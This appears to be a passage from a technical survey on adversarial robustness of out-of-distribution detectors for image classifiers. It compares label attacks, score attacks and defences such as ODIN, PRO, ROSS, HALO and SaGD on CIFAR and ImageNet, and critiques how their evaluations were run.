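| 6 | 12.0 | −1.000 | 0.0001 | −9.0 | 9 |

The loss rises throughout the attack, while every score rises up to the class boundary at $z=0$ and then falls. An attack that stops near the boundary therefore leaves an image with high scores on all four detectors, but one that reaches the wrong class's mean leaves an image with the same scores as the original. Beyond that mean, the energy score keeps falling, but the Mahalanobis distance rises again because the feature has moved past the range of either class.

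Even at the boundary, the rise in entropy may be too small to notice if the classifier is often unsure about ordinary images. A tie between two classes has an entropy of only 0.69, no matter how many classes there are, while the maximum for 1,000 classes is 6.9.

### Sixteen detectors under label attacks

Lorenz and colleagues attacked the test images of several classifiers using FGSM and PGD, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. They also used DeepFool, which has no fixed limit and searches for the smallest change that alters the label, so it tends to stop close to the decision boundary. PGD and DeepFool changed almost every label, while FGSM changed 59% on CIFAR-10 and 93% on ImageNet.

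The table gives the AUROC for five of the 16 detectors. Attacked familiar images replace the out-distribution set, so a high AUROC means that the detector separates attacked images from unattacked ones well. The nearest-neighbour score is an image's distance to the closest training images in feature space.

| Score (2024) | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | CIFAR-10, PGD | ImageNet, FGSM | ImageNet, DeepFool | ImageNet, PGD |
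|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.14% | 86.85% | 43.62% | 70.45% | 60.76% | 4.08% |
| Energy | 81.04% | 84.71% | 39.61% | 74.42% | 63.79% | 0.12% |
| Nearest neighbour | 82.08% | 85.84% | 69.18% | 68.43% | 58.09% | 55.74% |
| Mahalanobis | 79.22% | 79.60% | 84.48% | 52.93% | 49.18% | 99.95% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 80.66% | 85.75% | 82.70% | 73.33% | 65.11% | 95.23% |

The CIFAR-10 network was ResNet-18 and the ImageNet network was ResNet-50. On ImageNet, all 16 detectors had an AUROC above 50% after the single FGSM step. After PGD, 13 were below 50%, and 12 of those were below 6%. An energy AUROC of 0.12% means that attacked images almost always scored as more familiar than unaltered ones, even though the attack targeted the class label rather than the energy score.

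The two Mahalanobis scores moved in the opposite direction, as in the last row of the one-feature example. Features that overshoot the wrong class would explain both results, but Lorenz and colleagues don't test this. They attribute the results to the Mahalanobis distance's use of the covariance structure.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that all 16 detectors perform inadequately, and that only the two Mahalanobis scores partly detect FGSM, PGD and a version of PGD confined to a patch of the image. Their figures support the second conclusion only for PGD. The plain Mahalanobis score was close to chance under FGSM, as was the relative Mahalanobis score under the patch attack (50.99%).

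They also advise against testing with FGSM because it is weaker than PGD. FGSM is weaker at changing labels, but the plain Mahalanobis detector caught the stronger attack almost perfectly and missed the weaker one. Testing a detector with only the strongest label attack could therefore make it look better than it is.

An attack's settings also matter. *TriScore* repeats this kind of test with ten label attacks on ImageNet classifiers. On ResNet-50, the energy score's AUROC was 73.49% under FGSM, close to the 74.42% above. Under PGD it was 49.37%, compared with the 0.12% above, at the same limit of 4/255. Different numbers of steps, or stopping as soon as the label changes, could produce such a gap.

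### Confident mistakes in CLIP

Strong label attacks also lower the entropy of CLIP's predictions. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) used CLIP to classify images from 16 collections, including pets, flowers, cars and satellite photographs. They attacked it with PGD, CW (which targets a difference between logits) and AutoAttack (which combines several methods), each with 100 steps and a perturbation limit of 1/255. On most of the collections, all three attacks lowered both accuracy and entropy. CW, for example, cut average accuracy from 64.45% to 4.06%.

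A detector that rejects images with high entropy would therefore score many of these misclassified images as more acceptable than the originals. But people usually expect an uncertainty score to rise as an input gets harder or less like the training data.

CLIP's design may make confident mistakes easy to produce. Its logits are similarities between −1 and 1, divided by a temperature that can be as small as 0.01. At that temperature, raising one similarity by 0.05 raises its logit by 5, which multiplies the odds of that class by about 150. CLIP's predictions on unaltered images also often have high entropy, so an attack has plenty of room to lower it.

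*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite observation, that attacked images often lie near class boundaries and have higher predictive uncertainty than unaltered ones. Both observations can be right, since attacks stop at different distances past the boundary. The USAD detector compares how spread out the features are in a batch of incoming images and in a set of clean ones. At a limit of 4/255, ten attacked images were enough to trigger it almost every time. However, it flags the batch as a whole and doesn't identify which images to reject.

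Making a classifier's labels harder to change doesn't necessarily make its uncertainty scores more reliable. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared classifiers trained on attacked images. Several of the training methods improved accuracy under attack but made the uncertainty scores worse at separating correct answers from mistakes. Such a classifier makes fewer mistakes under attack, but a larger share of them may go undetected.

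### Attacking the label and the score together

As described earlier, the attack in *TriScore* aims for a wrong label and a low score at once. Besides energy, the detector there uses two other signals: how close the features are to a class boundary, and how much the prediction changes when the image is flipped or cropped. Each step of the attack moves the pixels by

$$\text{step size}\times\text{sign}\left(\frac{\nabla J}{\|\nabla J\|_2} - \lambda\,\frac{\nabla s}{\|\nabla s\|_2}\right)$$

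The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about the score $s$ compared with the label. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives an ordinary label attack. The attack succeeds on an image if the classifier gets it wrong and the detector accepts it at the usual 95% threshold.

| Network | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.25$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
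| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

Without the score term, the attack succeeded on 16% to 77% of the images, depending on the network. With the term set to the best weight for each network, it succeeded on 86% to 99%. Swin-T, which had looked the safest, was the easiest to fool.

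A small weight on the score helps so much because many pixels matter little for the label, and the attacker can use those to lower the score while barely weakening the attack on the label. If the two gradients are unrelated and have normally distributed entries of similar size, and both the loss and the score are linear, a sign step with weight $\lambda$ has $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$ of the full effect on the label loss and $\lambda/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$ of the full effect on the score. At $\lambda = 0.25$, the attacker keeps 97% of the effect on the label loss and gains 24% of the effect on the score.

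At $\lambda = 4$ the shares are reversed, and only 24% of the effect on the label loss remains. The two aims also conflict at the start, because the easiest way to make a correctly classified image look familiar is to strengthen its correct class. With a large weight, the image may never cross the decision boundary, in which case the attack fails because the image gets past the detector with its correct label.

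The figures at $\lambda = 4$ fit this explanation. The success rate includes images that the classifier got wrong before any attack, which made up 24.4%, 14.7%, 20.0% and 19.0% of the 2,000 test images for the four networks, in table order. The success rates are almost the same as these percentages, so the attack probably changed very few labels.

Those early mistakes don't explain the high success rates at the best weights, because the joint attack still succeeded on 85.1% to 99.4% of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly. At least 99.7% of these images ended up with a wrong label, so getting past the detector was the harder part. The attack ran only once per image, without restarts, so repeated runs might succeed more often.

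The same altered images also evaded five detectors the attack had not targeted, including MSP and energy, at least 99% of the time. The label term may explain some of this, since a label attack alone can lower those scores.

The detector catches few ordinary label attacks on Swin-T. Across the ten label attacks in the paper's main benchmark, it rejected only 6.8% of the attacked images, although its average AUROC there, 65.91%, was the best of the 16 detectors compared. The 16.3% for Swin-T, at the same threshold, corresponds to a much higher rejection rate of about five images in six, if that attack changed nearly every label.

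### What can each test show?

A detector that catches label attacks may still be easy to fool with an attack on its score. In 2024, the Mahalanobis distance detected PGD label attacks on ImageNet with an AUROC of 99.95%. In Fort's experiment, an attack on the same kind of score lowered the AUROC to 41.33% with a quarter of the perturbation limit. The experiments used different networks and images, but the attacks also had different aims, and a label attack isn't designed to keep the Mahalanobis distance low.

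The reverse also holds. A detector that gives every image the same score is impossible to move and catches nothing.

The label test suits cases where the attacker has the classifier but doesn't know there is a detector, for example when a company adds a private detector to a network that anyone can download. It also takes little work, because testers can use one set of attacked images to compare many detectors. It can't show whether an unfamiliar image can pass as familiar, because it starts from familiar images.

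The score test covers that case and must be rerun for every detector. For familiar images, an attacker usually wants the system to accept a wrong answer, and the joint test matches that goal most closely. Its result depends on how well the weight is searched. Trying only $\lambda = 4$ would have wrongly suggested that *TriScore* resists the attack.

Lorenz and colleagues recommend testing every new detector against at least strong label attacks. They put attacks designed around the detector at the last of four levels of testing, and don't regard withstanding them as the ultimate goal for OOD detection. Strong label attacks are a reasonable minimum for a benchmark, but passing only the first level is no evidence that a detector can withstand an attacker who knows how it works. *TriScore* states that its detector is not robust to an attacker who takes it into account.

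## Can changing or smoothing the input at test time protect the score?

Adding noise to an image before scoring it makes the score harder for an attack to change, but it also makes the detector worse on ordinary images. Stoica and colleagues built a detector called ROSS on this idea in 2026. Under an out-to-in attack on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 4/255, one version of ROSS had an AUROC of 74.58%, compared with 43.52% for the same score without the noise. Two older detectors move each image along the gradient instead, which gives less protection and sometimes helps against only one direction of attack.

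### ODIN: a gradient sign step inside the detector

The ODIN detector comes from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$, often 1,000, and takes one small sign step before computing the score. With $m$ as the predicted class and $\eta$ as the step size, the detector computes

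$$s_T(x) = -\log p_m(x;T), \qquad \tilde x = x - \eta\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x s_T(x)\big), \qquad s_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = s_T(\tilde x)$$

The middle formula is the out-to-in attack, and Liang and colleagues credit FGSM as its inspiration. The attacker applies the step only to unfamiliar images, whereas ODIN applies it to every image. The step therefore helps detection if it shifts the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones.

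To first order, ODIN's step lowers the score by $\eta\|\nabla s_T\|_1$. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues found that this L1 norm tended to be larger for familiar images than for unfamiliar images with the same softmax score. If the norms are 50 and 20 and both images start with the same score, a step of 0.004, about one brightness level, lowers the familiar image's score by 0.20 and the unfamiliar one's by 0.08, leaving a gap of 0.12. But if an attacker first changes the unfamiliar image by 0.012, its score drops by 0.24, and ODIN's step lowers it by another 0.08. The total drop of 0.32 makes the unfamiliar image look more familiar than the familiar one.

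The high temperature keeps the gradient from vanishing. At $T = 1{,}000$ all $K$ classes have a probability close to $1/K$, however confident the network is at $T = 1$, and the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla s_T \approx -\frac{1}{T}\Big(\nabla f_m - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \nabla f_j\Big)$$

Dividing by $T$ doesn't change the signs, so the step raises the top logit relative to the average.

In the original test, ODIN cut the FPR95 of that DenseNet from 34.7% to 4.3% on cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures. Liang and colleagues tuned the temperature and step size on 1,000 other images from the same unfamiliar set, although they report that the choice of tuning set hardly matters. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changed the method to choose the step size without unfamiliar images.

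Later results were less favourable to ODIN. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested it on OpenOOD's ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10. ODIN averaged an AUROC of 86.26%, compared with 89.83% for MSP, and beat MSP on only one of six unfamiliar datasets, the handwritten digits. They think ODIN's change to the input makes the network falsely confident about unfamiliar images that resemble the training data, but adds little confidence on familiar images, where confidence is already high.

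### PRO: the opposite step

Chen, Yeh and colleagues therefore reversed the step. Their method, PRO, can be added to several existing scores. It raises the score of every image in a few sign steps and keeps the highest value found:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x s(x_t)\big), \qquad s_{\text{PRO}}(x) = \max_{0\le t\le K} s(x_t)$$

Here $K$ is the number of steps, at most seven. The detector runs a small in-to-out attack on its own input. Training makes a classifier's output fairly stable around familiar images but not around unfamiliar ones, so its confidence should drop further on unfamiliar images. Taking the maximum is necessary because a large step can overshoot, and for many unfamiliar images a large step meant to lower the classifier's confidence raised it instead.

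On the same CIFAR-10 networks, PRO raised the average AUROC of generalised entropy (GEN) from 90.30% to 91.79%. PRO helped little on ImageNet, where confidence on many familiar images also fell.

The reasons given for ODIN and PRO are hard to reconcile. If the score is linear, equal steps up and down change it by the same amount. Familiar images with larger gradients would then gain more confidence from ODIN's step but also lose more from PRO's. Saturation may resolve part of the conflict, because MSP has almost no gradient on confident familiar images at $T = 1$. But Chen, Yeh and colleagues also list a temperature of 1,000 for one version of PRO on CIFAR-10, and that version reached 91.48%. The two methods were also developed on different networks, whose gradients may differ in size.

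### Partial protection, mostly in one direction

Stoica and colleagues attacked both methods in 2026. The table gives the AUROC at a limit of 4/255 and lists each method under a score to compare it with.

| Score | CIFAR-100, out-to-in | CIFAR-100, in-to-out | CIFAR-10, out-to-in | CIFAR-10, in-to-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 21.83% | 32.40% | 25.06% | 48.73% |
| ODIN | 31.36% | 27.76% | 25.85% | 50.43% |
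| fDBD | 30.40% | 32.94% | 43.52% | 58.89% |
| PRO-fDBD | 28.38% | 38.82% | 47.59% | 72.38% |
| GEN | 23.29% | 23.24% | 24.07% | 52.36% |
| PRO-GEN | 22.78% | 24.03% | 41.28% | 71.85% |

On CIFAR-100, ODIN did better than MSP when the attacker disguised unfamiliar images and worse when the attacker disguised familiar ones. PRO-fDBD showed the reverse pattern against fDBD. (The paper's text swaps ODIN's two CIFAR-100 figures. Those in its results table, used here, agree with its explanation.)

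PRO's step is too small to undo an out-to-in attack, even though it works against one. For PRO-GEN on CIFAR-10, Chen, Yeh and colleagues list five steps of 0.001 on normalised images. If the standard deviation used for normalising is 0.25, the five steps together change each pixel by at most a third of a brightness level, while the attacker here can change it by up to four levels.

The step's effect on the unattacked images may matter more. After an in-to-out attack, the altered familiar images already have high scores that can't rise much further. PRO raises the scores of the unaltered unfamiliar images, which separates the two sets again. ODIN may also separate them after an out-to-in attack, by lowering the scores of the unaltered familiar images.

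There is little evidence for one-sided protection outside CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, PRO helped in both directions, although more against in-to-out attacks. ODIN could also have done worse than MSP on CIFAR-100 because MSP's vanishing gradient probably weakened the in-to-out attack on MSP. ODIN beat the energy score in both directions on CIFAR-100 (energy had 22.73% and 20.47%).

### Median smoothing

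Random noise doesn't favour either direction. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used it to protect networks that draw boxes around objects in photographs. Its method, median smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and takes the median of the outputs. One extreme output can shift a mean a long way but hardly affects a median. For the outputs 1, 1, 1, 1 and 100, the mean is 20.8 and the median is 1.

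The method comes with a bound. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the perturbation has L2 norm below $\epsilon_2$, the median for the altered image lies between two percentiles of the original image's noisy outputs:

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\epsilon_2}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

ROSS uses $\sigma = 0.1$, or about 25 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing every value of a CIFAR image by one level gives an L2 norm of about 0.22, so the bound allows the median to move anywhere from the 1.5th to the 98.5th percentile of the original image's noisy outputs. At two levels, the range excludes less than 0.001% of those outputs at each end. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing against the attacks used to test ROSS, and any protection against them has to be measured.

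### How ROSS scores an image

ROSS works with an existing score, such as GEN or fDBD, and doesn't retrain the network.

1. It makes 25 copies of the image and adds different Gaussian noise to each.
2. It computes the existing score for every copy and takes the median, $M$.
3. It measures how far each score lies from $M$ and takes the median of these distances, $D$. This is the spread.
4. If $M$ is below a threshold $t$, the image already looks familiar, and ROSS lowers its score further. The reduction is larger when the spread is small.

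The threshold $t$ is the 95th percentile of $M$ on familiar images kept out of training. With high scores meaning unfamiliar, the formula simplifies to

$$s_{\text{ROSS}}(x) = M - \frac{\lambda}{D}\,\max(0,\, t-M)$$

where $\lambda$, usually 0.05, sets the size of the bonus. Here are three images with five copies each and $t = 5$:

| Scores of the noisy copies | Median | Spread | ROSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
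| 3.9, 3.95, 4, 4.05, 4.1 | 4 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| 3.2, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 4.9 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| 5.9, 5.95, 6, 6.05, 6.1 | 6 | 0.05 | 6.0 |

The first two have the same median, but the stable one gets a much larger bonus. The third is just as stable but gets no bonus, because some unfamiliar images have stable, high scores, and giving them a bonus would make them look familiar.

The bonus relies on familiar images having more stable scores. This held for GEN on CIFAR-10, where the spread alone separated the two sets with an AUROC of 70.45%. But Stoica and colleagues measured 34.35% on CIFAR-100 and 38.44% on ImageNet, so unfamiliar images were usually more stable there. On unattacked images, the bonus changed GEN's AUROC very little. ROSS-GEN had 84.72% on CIFAR-10 and the plain median 83.73%, and the two were within 0.03 points of each other on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. With the energy score, the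 plain median was better by 3 points. The paper doesn't report results for the median alone under attack, so it's unclear whether the bonus adds any robustness.

### ROSS under attack

The strongest version overall, ROSS-fDBD, gave these results against 40-step PGD. Each cell has the FPR95 and then the AUROC.

| Limit | CIFAR-10, out-to-in | CIFAR-10, in-to-out | CIFAR-100, out-to-in | CIFAR-100, in-to-out |
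|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 51.05% / 81.02% | 52.46% / 80.98% | 72.10% / 65.42% | 73.67% / 64.47% |
| 4/255 | 60.51% / 74.58% | 64.47% / 74.34% | 77.52% / 58.48% | 80.43% / 57.13% |
| 8/255 | 81.99% / 58.81% | 84.39% / 59.10% | 86.30% / 44.72% | 90.68% / 42.59% |

ROSS's AUROC differs by at most about 2 points between the two attack directions, which supports the claim that it isn't one-sided. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its out-to-in AUROC was 41 points higher than undefended fDBD's. However, most of this gain lies between 17.86% and chance, a range where a detector is of little use.

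The bonus can't move an image across the threshold $t$, because it leaves scores above $t$ unchanged and only lowers those below. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, ROSS and the plain median should therefore accept almost the same unfamiliar ones. Yet with GEN on unattacked CIFAR-10, the paper gives an FPR95 of 45.77% for ROSS and 53.79% for the median. This is probably because the paper uses OpenOOD v1.5's version of FPR95, the share of familiar images rejected when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. If so, the paper's other FPR95 values also have this meaning, including those read earlier as shares of accepted images.

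At 8/255, ROSS-fDBD would be unacceptable in a working system because it either accepts 82% of the disguised images or has to reject 82% of the familiar ones to catch nearly all of the disguised ones.

### More noise, less accuracy

The amount of noise decides how robust ROSS is. The table shows the AUROC of ROSS-GEN on CIFAR-10 under the out-to-in attack.

| Noise $\sigma$ | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
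|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15% | 77.65% | 55.65% | 18.94% |
| 0.05 | 89.55% | 79.34% | 66.65% | 43.85% |
| 0.1 | 84.72% | 78.78% | 71.62% | 54.32% |
| 0.25 | 58.84% | 57.71% | 57.21% | 50.46% |

With the most noise, the attack hardly changes the AUROC, but the detector is close to chance even without it. Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1 and call the loss on unattacked images minimal. The loss is about 6 points compared with the lowest noise level, and similar compared with the 90.30% that Chen, Yeh and colleagues measured for plain GEN. Someone worried only about changes of two levels would do better with 0.05.

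In slides on defences that randomly transform the input, Gao describes a trade-off between robustness and invariance. A network that gives a noisy copy the same output as the original keeps its accuracy, but an attacker's changes are then likely to still work after the noise is added.

The running time is less of a problem. On a desktop graphics card, ROSS with 25 copies took 11.43 milliseconds per image, compared with 9.6 for plain MSP.

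### Was the adaptive attack strong enough?

The attacks in these tables use the gradient of the existing score on the image without noise. They don't account for ROSS's copies, median or bonus, so they aren't adaptive attacks on ROSS.

An attacker who knows about the noise can average the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, much as attacks on dropout models average it over many networks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls this expectation over transformation (EOT). Stoica and colleagues ran an EOT attack on ROSS itself on CIFAR-10, with five samples and a limit of 4/255. It was weaker than the ordinary attack, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher and the FPR95 about 7 points lower.

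They argue that the ordinary gradient gives a precise direction, while EOT relies on noisy estimates. They also cite *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), which found that EOT has no advantage over PGD unless the noise is much stronger than in ROSS. Black-box attacks didn't reliably work within 8/255 either.

These reasons explain why the attack was weak, but they don't show that ROSS is strong. An attacker could reuse a perturbation found by attacking another score under the same limit, so an adaptive attack that does less damage to ROSS than that perturbation hasn't found the best one. Gao and colleagues also found that most random defences fail against ordinary PGD, which leaves EOT little to add. ROSS partly withstands ordinary PGD, so an adaptive attack has more to gain. The black-box result is little evidence of how ROSS would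 perform against an attacker who has the network's weights.

Five samples is also a small number. If the random errors are independent, averaging five gradients reduces them by a factor of about 2.2, while averaging 150 reduces them by a factor of about 12. *Stochastic Security* (2020) says EOT attacks usually use 10 to 30 samples, and it used 150 to evaluate its own random defence reliably. The median makes the problem worse because it depends on only one of the copies at a time, so an attack that differentiates it directly gets the gradient of a single noisy image. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) calls random defences notoriously difficult to evaluate and finds that randomness rarely helps unless a defence uses it in a principled way.

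A stronger test would start from the ordinary attack's perturbation and improve it using at least 100 fresh noisy copies per step. It could lower the mean of their scores, which has a smoother gradient than the median. Once the median was below $t$, the attack could also reduce the spread to get the bonus meant for familiar images. The tester would repeat this from several random starts, at all three limits and in both directions, against ROSS with its full 25 copies.

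The final scores should use several noise draws per image, separate from those used to create the attack. If people can resubmit an image, one that passes one time in five has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

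## Can training or a mathematical guarantee protect the score?

Training a network on attacked images protects the score better than adding noise at test time, but the protection is far from complete. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, Lyons Keenan and colleagues altered unfamiliar images to look familiar, within a limit of 8/255. Their 2025 training method, HALO, kept an average AUROC of 79.6%. ROSS-fDBD, which relies on noise, had 58.8% at the same limit and on the same six unfamiliar datasets. A mathematical guarantee covers every possible attack within the limit. In a 2020 test of CIFAR-10 classifiers against CIFAR-100 images, the best guaranteed AUROC was 54.2%, barely above chance.

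### Training against the worst perturbation

Adversarial training solves one problem inside another. The inner problem is to find the perturbation that does the most damage to each training image. The outer problem is to choose the network's weights $\theta$ so that even this damage is small. For a detector, the objective can be

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \text{CE}\big(p(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \text{CE}\big(p(x'+\delta),\,U\big)\Big]$$

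Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training images, CE is the cross-entropy loss and $U$ gives every class the same probability. The first term trains the network to keep giving the correct class $y$ a high probability when someone alters a familiar image. The second trains it to spread probability evenly across the classes for an altered outlier $x'$. The outliers come from a separate collection, as in outlier exposure.

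Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates the solution with a few PGD steps on each image in a batch. Training then updates the network's weights and repeats the process on the next batch. If the training attack is weak, the network may learn to withstand only weak attacks.

This is the objective of ALOE, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020. ATOM (2021) adds an extra class for unfamiliar images and attacks some of the outliers but none of the familiar images. ATD (Azizmalayeri and colleagues, 2022) takes features from a classifier that has already been adversarially trained. A discriminator network learns to tell familiar features from unfamiliar ones, while a generator supplies artificial outliers.

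Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested whether a network must train on both attacked familiar examples and attacked outliers. Their data were points in a plane, with two square regions for the familiar classes and two for the outliers. Training on attacked familiar points protected the labels and stopped in-to-out attacks, but out-to-in attacks still worked. Training on attacked outliers had the opposite result. Only the network trained on both withstood both attacks. The others failed even though the regions were far enough apart for a perfect solution to exist.

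### HALO

HALO separates accuracy on unaltered images from stability under attack. For a familiar image with label $y$ and an outlier $x'$, the losses are

$$\ell_{\text{in}} = \text{CE}\big(p(x),y\big) + \beta\max_\delta \text{KL}\big(p(x),p(x+\delta)\big) + \gamma\,\text{CE}\big(p(x+2\delta),\tilde y\big)$$

$$\ell_{\text{outlier}} = \text{KL}\big(p(x'),U\big) + \beta\max_\delta \text{KL}\big(p(x'),p(x'+\delta)\big)$$

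and the total is the average of $\ell_{\text{in}}$ plus $\eta$ times the average of $\ell_{\text{outlier}}$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The usual weights are $\beta = 3$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\eta = 2$.

The first term in each line gives the unaltered image low entropy if it is familiar and high entropy if it is an outlier. The second term keeps the probabilities from moving under attack. As training proceeds, familiar images have peaked probabilities, so the attack flattens those probabilities and becomes an in-to-out attack. Outliers have flat probabilities, so the same formula produces an out-to-in attack.

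Keeping all the probabilities fixed is stricter than necessary to protect the score. Changing (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) leaves the entropy at 0.325, but the divergence between the two is 1.76. The stricter condition makes sense for a classifier that also has to give correct labels.

The third term in $\ell_{\text{in}}$, the helper term, addresses a side effect of adversarial training, which can make a network stable over a larger distance than necessary and so reduce its accuracy. HALO doubles the perturbation and trains the network to give the resulting image the label $\tilde y$ that an ordinary, undefended network gives to $x+\delta$. This label is often wrong for the original image, so training on it discourages stability beyond the limit. In a comparison at similar accuracy under attack, the helper term raised the average AUROC by about 2 points, both with and without attacks on the score.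 Removing the outlier terms instead lowered it by about 16 points without an attack and 18 to 19 under one-sided attacks, so most of the benefit comes from the outliers.

The table averages the AUROCs that Lyons Keenan and colleagues report for six unfamiliar datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. All the methods used a ResNet-18, and the attacks had 40 steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

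| Training method | No attack | In-to-out | Out-to-in | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 96.7% | 9.5% | 64.6% | 0.5% |
| ALOE | 76.5% | 53.1% | 59.0% | 35.9% |
| ATD | 88.0% | 66.1% | 72.3% | 48.9% |
| HALO | 91.1% | 77.8% | 79.6% | 61.8% |

ATOM trains only against out-to-in attacks, so its results match the experiment in the plane. HALO has the best average under every attack, but its FPR95 still rises from 35.8% to 54.6% when the attacker disguises unfamiliar images. This error rate is high for a detector people need to rely on, whichever set counts as positive.

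HALO's lead over ATD depends partly on the training data. The original ATD used a feature network trained with 500,000 extra images, and the comparison above left those images out. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues gave both methods the extra data and a longer training run, the averages for the out-to-in attack were almost equal, at 80.1% for HALO and 79.8% for ATD. HALO kept a lead of about 5 points against in-to-out attacks. ATD's nearly perfect results on handwritten digits raise its average, but it also did slightly better than HALO on photographs of places when the attacker disguised them.

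### Did the attack on HALO find the worst case?

The attack targets the score, using the logit-based objective described earlier. Adding steps barely lowered the out-to-in AUROC, which was 80.15% after five steps, 79.59% after 40 and 79.56% after 120. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tried Square Attack, which uses no gradients, with 1,000 attempts per image. On CIFAR-100 images, HALO's AUROC was 78.39% under Square Attack, 78.34% when the images had been altered to fool ATD, and 67.93% under PGD. If HALO's gradients had been useless, the two attacks that don't need them would probably have lowered the AUROC more than PGD did.

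These checks are better than most, but they could be more thorough. When two classes are nearly tied, the out-to-in objective raises both logits by similar amounts and may not break the tie. A tester could lower the entropy more by trying each class in turn and raising the probability of that class alone.

HALO's AUROC on unaltered images is about 5 points below that of outlier exposure. Its classification accuracy is 84.22%, falling to 47.55% when AutoAttack targets the labels. Lyons Keenan and colleagues give no accuracy for an undefended network trained in the same way, so their results don't show how much accuracy HALO loses. They suggest adjusting $\beta$ separately for familiar images and outliers to suit the expected attack, but the best settings improved the relevant average by only 0.4 to 0.6 points.

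The protection also depends heavily on the familiar data. With CIFAR-100 and the same limit, HALO's average AUROC was 77.24% without an attack, 52.02% with an attack in either direction and 30.05% with both sets attacked. Accuracy was 60.54%. With German traffic signs as the familiar data and textures as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC was still 98.33% after the out-to-in attack and 94.25% with both sets attacked. Street signs look very different from close-up textures, so this result is little evidence of how a detector would handle other kinds of sign.

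Complex boundaries between 100 classes, mentioned earlier as a possible cause, don't seem to explain most of the weakness on CIFAR-100. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained on only 25 of the classes, the average out-to-in AUROC rose by about 5 points, to 57.5%. But the smaller version also had a quarter as many training images, which may have hidden part of the benefit of having fewer classes.

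### A defence that looks stronger than it may be

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) reports much higher numbers for a later defence, SaGD, which is trained without any outliers. The network represents each image in two curved spaces, one like the surface of a sphere and one hyperbolic, and the training keeps each familiar class compact. The OOD score is the distance from an image's features $z$ to those of its $k$-th nearest training image, $\|z-z_k\|_2$.

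Training uses images altered by Jitter, an attack on the class label that adds noise to its own objective. It also uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which perturbs the weights. Leaving out the adjustments for curved spaces, each update is

$$\theta^* = \theta + \rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L}{\|\nabla_\theta L\|_2}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta^*)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is now the learning rate. The first part moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The second uses the gradient at that worse point to update the original weights. This favours weights around which the loss is fairly flat, and Li and colleagues argue that such a loss makes adversarial training converge better.

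Each AUROC in the next table is an average over six unfamiliar sets. The attacks had a limit of 8/255, and PGD and CW took ten steps.

| Familiar data | Method | No attack | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ATD | 94.15% | 90.70% | 79.63% | 79.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | SaGD | 95.77% | 92.99% | 94.70% | 95.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | ATD | 82.90% | 76.37% | 66.18% | 76.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | SaGD | 87.26% | 86.78% | 88.13% | 87.32% |

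These are standard attacks on a classifier's label, and Li and colleagues describe no attack on the nearest-neighbour distance. The attacks also don't seem to target the score, because SaGD's reported AUROC on CIFAR-100 was higher under PGD and CW than without an attack. An attacker who targets the score can always leave an image unchanged, so a competent attack on the score should not raise the AUROC.

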